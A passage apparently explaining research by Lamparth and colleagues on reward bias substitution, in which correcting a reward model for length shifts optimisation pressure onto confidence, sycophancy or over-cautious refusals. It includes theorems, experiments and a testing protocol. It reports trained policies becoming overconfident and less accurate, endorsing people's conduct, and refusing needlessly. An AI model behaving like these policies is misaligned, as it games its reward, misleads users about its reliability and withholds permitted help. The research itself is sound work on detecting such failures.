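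The policy, however, produces new responses, whose features are correlated as they are in the reference policy. If the features are jointly normal with covariance matrix $\Sigma$ under the reference policy, and the reward has weights $c$, completing the square as before shows that the features average $\Sigma c/\beta$ under the optimised policy. Removing a weight of $a$ on length therefore changes the average of another feature $j$ by $-\Sigma_{j1}a/\beta$, where $\Sigma_{j1}$ is the covariance of feature $j$ with length.

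Suppose the reference policy hedges more in long answers, so that length has a correlation of −0.4 with expressed confidence, and that its long answers are slightly better, so that length has a correlation of 0.2 with quality. If all three features have variance 1, removing a length weight of 0.1 at $\beta = 0.02$ shortens responses by 5 standard deviations, raises confidence by 2 and lowers quality by 1. In the linear model, the reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction. Confidence rises because the correction removes the reward for long answers, which hedge more. Lamparth and colleagues call this effect reward bias substitution, but describe it as optimisation pressure moving onto another feature.

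In direct preference optimisation, Ryan Park and colleagues (cited by Lamparth and colleagues) found that the implicit reward correlated with length only weakly on the preference data but substantially on the trained policy's own responses. After they added a length penalty to the loss, length still explained between 19% and 37% of the variance in the implicit reward on policy responses in 11 of 12 settings.

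### The possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing two optimised policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the corrected reward. They ask whether the true reward changed and whether the average of any other spurious feature changed.

| True reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful mitigation | Contaminated success |
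| Stays the same | Silent non-op | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The outcome can also depend on the audit distribution the developer used to estimate the correction. If the reward is linear in the features, the regression gives the same weights on any adequate dataset. If the reward curves upwards with length, the slope is steeper among long responses and may be negative among short ones. In one simulation, the estimated reliance on the target feature was 1.0 when the feature averaged zero in the audit data, and −1.4 when it averaged −1.5. The correction based on the first estimate caused harmful substitution, and the correction based on the second led to a contaminated success.

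That second result shows a weakness in the table. Subtracting a negative coefficient adds a bonus for the feature, and by the paper's formulas the policy's average on it rises by 0.70. The table leaves out changes in the target feature, so a correction that increases the bias it was meant to remove can count as a success. It also counts any change in another spurious feature as substitution, even a change towards the reference policy's normal level. Developers should therefore report changes in the target feature too, and give the direction of every change.

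### Why a test set can't certify success

The main theorem is that no score computed on the audit distribution can always distinguish between successful mitigation, contaminated success, harmful substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the test set.

The proof uses one reward model and four reference policies. The model's reward is the sum of length, a second spurious feature and quality, each with weight 1, and the true reward is quality alone. In the audit data the three features are uncorrelated, and the correction removes length. The reference policies differ only in how length correlates with the other two features. The table gives the resulting changes in multiples of $1/\beta$. It uses 0.1 for a correlation that the proof only requires to be small and positive.

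| Length's correlation with second feature | Length's correlation with quality | Change in second feature | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four cases differ only in the policies' own responses. The audit data, the rewards and the correction are the same in all four, so every score computed from them is also the same.

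In the two cases with substitution, the second spurious feature falls from $1.5/\beta$ to $1/\beta$, whereas a developer would worry about it rising. The theorem doesn't depend on the direction of this change. Changing the correlation in those two rows from 0.5 to −0.5 makes the feature rise from $0.5/\beta$ to $1/\beta$ and leaves the rest of the proof intact.

A more important condition is that the audit data don't come from the reference policy. If they do, and $\beta$ is known, the tester can weight each response by $e^{r/\beta}$, normalised within each prompt, to estimate the optimised policy's behaviour without training it. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge this exception but warn that the estimate is unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. For the shift of 5 standard deviations, the weights are so uneven that the tester would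 need about 70 billion sampled responses to learn as much as from one response by the optimised policy.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but test scores can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues describe a study by Xueru Wen and colleagues, who trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised a policy against each. The reward models' accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation with the outcome of 0.75 under best-of-N and 0.61 under reinforcement learning. A developer can reasonably use such scores to discard bad reward models before a more demanding test.

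Ranking scores also don't detect changes of scale, which alter the optimised policy if $\beta$ stays the same. Corrections usually change the scale and can increase it. In an example from the paper, three correlated features have weights of 0.5, 1 and 1. Removing the first raises the typical size of the scores from 1.12 to 1.41, because that feature had been partly cancelling the others.

A second theorem is that responses from the two optimised policies are enough to tell the outcomes apart. The proof is that the tester can use these responses to compute each policy's average true reward and average of each spurious feature, subtract, and look up the differences in the table of outcomes. Those differences define the outcomes, so the theorem nearly restates the definitions, but it is still useful because it identifies what to measure. It also applies to direct preference optimisation, where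 the tester compares the policies before and after the change in training.

### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To test whether substitution happens in practice, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model with $\beta = 0.02$. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that reinforces responses scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward for every 100 tokens, and trained four policies for 600 steps at each setting. They measured accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU and on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions for which the policy also had to state its confidence.

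| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The larger penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy answered far fewer factual questions correctly while reporting slightly higher confidence. Its confidence also predicted its accuracy less well, with the chance that a correct answer came with higher confidence than a wrong one falling from 0.72 to 0.65. Training without a penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them. The rate at which the policy abandoned correct answers under pushback did not change significantly.

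Lamparth and colleagues classify this as harmful substitution of confidence for length. They argue that reward models favour confident answers and that a length penalty discourages hedging. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without the penalty and by 43 with it. The harm is clear, but the explanation is less certain because 15 of the extra 19 points came from lower accuracy. The team also did not count refusals or test whether confidence had more influence on the reward with the penalty. A regression of reward on confidence among responses of similar length to the same prompt would help settle the question.

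The penalty may also have been too large. Training without it added only 12 tokens to the average response, although a cap of 256 tokens limited the growth. A penalty of 4 brought responses back to roughly their starting length, and the fall in accuracy was within the margin of error. The damage was clear at a penalty of 8, which pushed responses 22 tokens below their starting length. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the unclear result at 4 to having only four runs, which is possible, since even at 8 the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy spans 0.29 to 0.52.

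Some independent evidence supports the general pattern. According to Lamparth and colleagues, Yuchun Miao and colleagues applied the same kind of penalty to three other language models and found that the policies still deteriorated late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. They showed this with examples and did not measure it against a policy trained without the penalty.

Length also appears to be linked to sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the person was not reliably linked to the length of the full response. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement,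 but the evidence is only correlational, and sycophancy did not rise significantly in the GRPO experiment.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

Lamparth and colleagues also retested two corrections from the previous section, the length curve that Huang and colleagues subtract from the scores and the direction that Fein and colleagues remove from the hidden state. A small Llama model wrote 64 responses to each prompt, and they selected the response that each of five reward models scored highest. On AlpacaEval, a set of general requests, the length curve cut the average size of the pooled correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. The results were much worse among responses to the same prompt, which are the only responses best-of-N compares.

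| Reward model | Within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval, before and after | Within-prompt correlation on GSM8K, before and after | AlpacaEval win rate against uncorrected model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168, 0.048 | 0.297, 0.015 | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061, −0.099 | 0.030, 0.146 | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134, −0.065 | 0.022, 0.112 | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065, −0.138 | −0.005, 0.134 | 48.2% |
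| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088, −0.228 | −0.024, 0.074 | 51.2% |

On AlpacaEval, the correlation changed from positive to negative for three of the four newer models and stayed negative for the fourth. On the maths questions in GSM8K, the same method left all four with a larger positive correlation. The effects on quality were mostly small. Length-adjusted win rates stayed within 2 points of even, though the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI's model chose on GSM8K fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

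Removing a direction did better, moving every within-prompt correlation on AlpacaEval towards zero and raising the win rate above 50% for four of the five models. With AllenAI's model, however, the win rate fell to 46.2%. Lamparth, Fein and Kochenderfer, who helped run this comparison, had also helped develop the winning method.

This experiment supports the theorem less than it appears to. The theorem concerns failures that no test on fixed data can catch, but a better test of that kind would have caught this one, because a tester can compute both the pooled and within-prompt correlations from the same responses. Still, the result is a practical warning that a nearly perfect pooled figure can accompany a stronger bias in the comparisons that determine which response the user sees.

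### What published studies report

Lamparth and colleagues then reviewed 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, the true reward fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the best-of-N retest. Another twelve reported that the optimised policy improved, but did not track a stated list of other spurious features. The remaining thirteen did not measure the policy's true reward. None of the 30 measured expressed confidence in the optimised policy's responses.

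No work in the survey therefore provides enough evidence of a clean success. Many of the corrections may still have worked, and the twelve that improved the policy are useful even if some other bias grew. The survey applies its own standard, which came after most of these works.

### A protocol for testing the optimised policy

Before training, the developer should write down the spurious features to track and choose a stand-in for the true reward. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. An automated search can suggest others. Lamparth and colleagues cite one that Zifan Wang and colleagues ran on the reward model used in the GRPO experiment. Of 17 candidate features, 10 raised the reward model's scores but lowered a language-model judge's scores. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

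The choice of stand-in can change the conclusion. The GRPO run is a harmful substitution by TriviaQA accuracy but would be neutral by MMLU accuracy. The stand-in should cover the tasks the system will perform. If the stand-in is a judge, it should not follow the same instructions or rubric as the reward model, because it would then tend to approve the same mistakes.

Next, the developer optimises against both the original and the corrected reward model, starting from at least two reference policies from different model families. Best-of-N is enough for a first check, but it moves features much less than reinforcement learning can, so a short reinforcement learning run is the better test if the final system will be trained that way. For each starting policy, the developer reports the change in the true reward and in every tracked feature, including the one the correction targets.

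Small changes need a margin of error. To detect a change of 0.1 standard deviations in a feature at the usual 95% level, the developer needs about 770 independent responses from each policy. The developer also needs several training runs, because runs that differ only in random seed can produce quite different policies. With ten independent features, the chance that at least one appears to change by luck is about 40%. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms to miss fewer real substitutions, but a developer could instead retest any feature that appears to change.

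The developer should also report the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of responses before and after the correction. If it changed, rescaling the corrected scores to the old standard deviation shows how much of the change in the policy came from the scale alone. If the true reward falls, the developer can try partial corrections, such as a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the full one. If one of these beats the uncorrected reward, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information, and a weaker correction won't solve the problem.

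The protocol depends on correctly dividing spurious features from relevant ones. Lamparth and colleagues count a feature as spurious only if the true reward does not vary with it in the audit data once the other listed features are known. Length often fails this test because it correlates with completeness, which may not be on the list. Length is then classed as relevant, so a correction for sycophancy that doubled the length of every response could count as a clean success. The protocol also can't detect movement onto an unmeasured feature, so Lamparth and colleagues recommend claiming only that no substitution occurred among the tracked features.

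Finally, averages can hide changes that cancel out. If a policy becomes more confident in its wrong answers and less confident in its right ones, its average confidence may stay the same. The same can happen with length if responses become longer on coding questions and shorter on cooking questions. Breaking the results down by question type and correctness can reveal these changes. To check that the reward model's outputs still vary only with observable features, the developer can repeat the matched-pair test on responses from the optimised policy, since the original test set may not contain responses like these.
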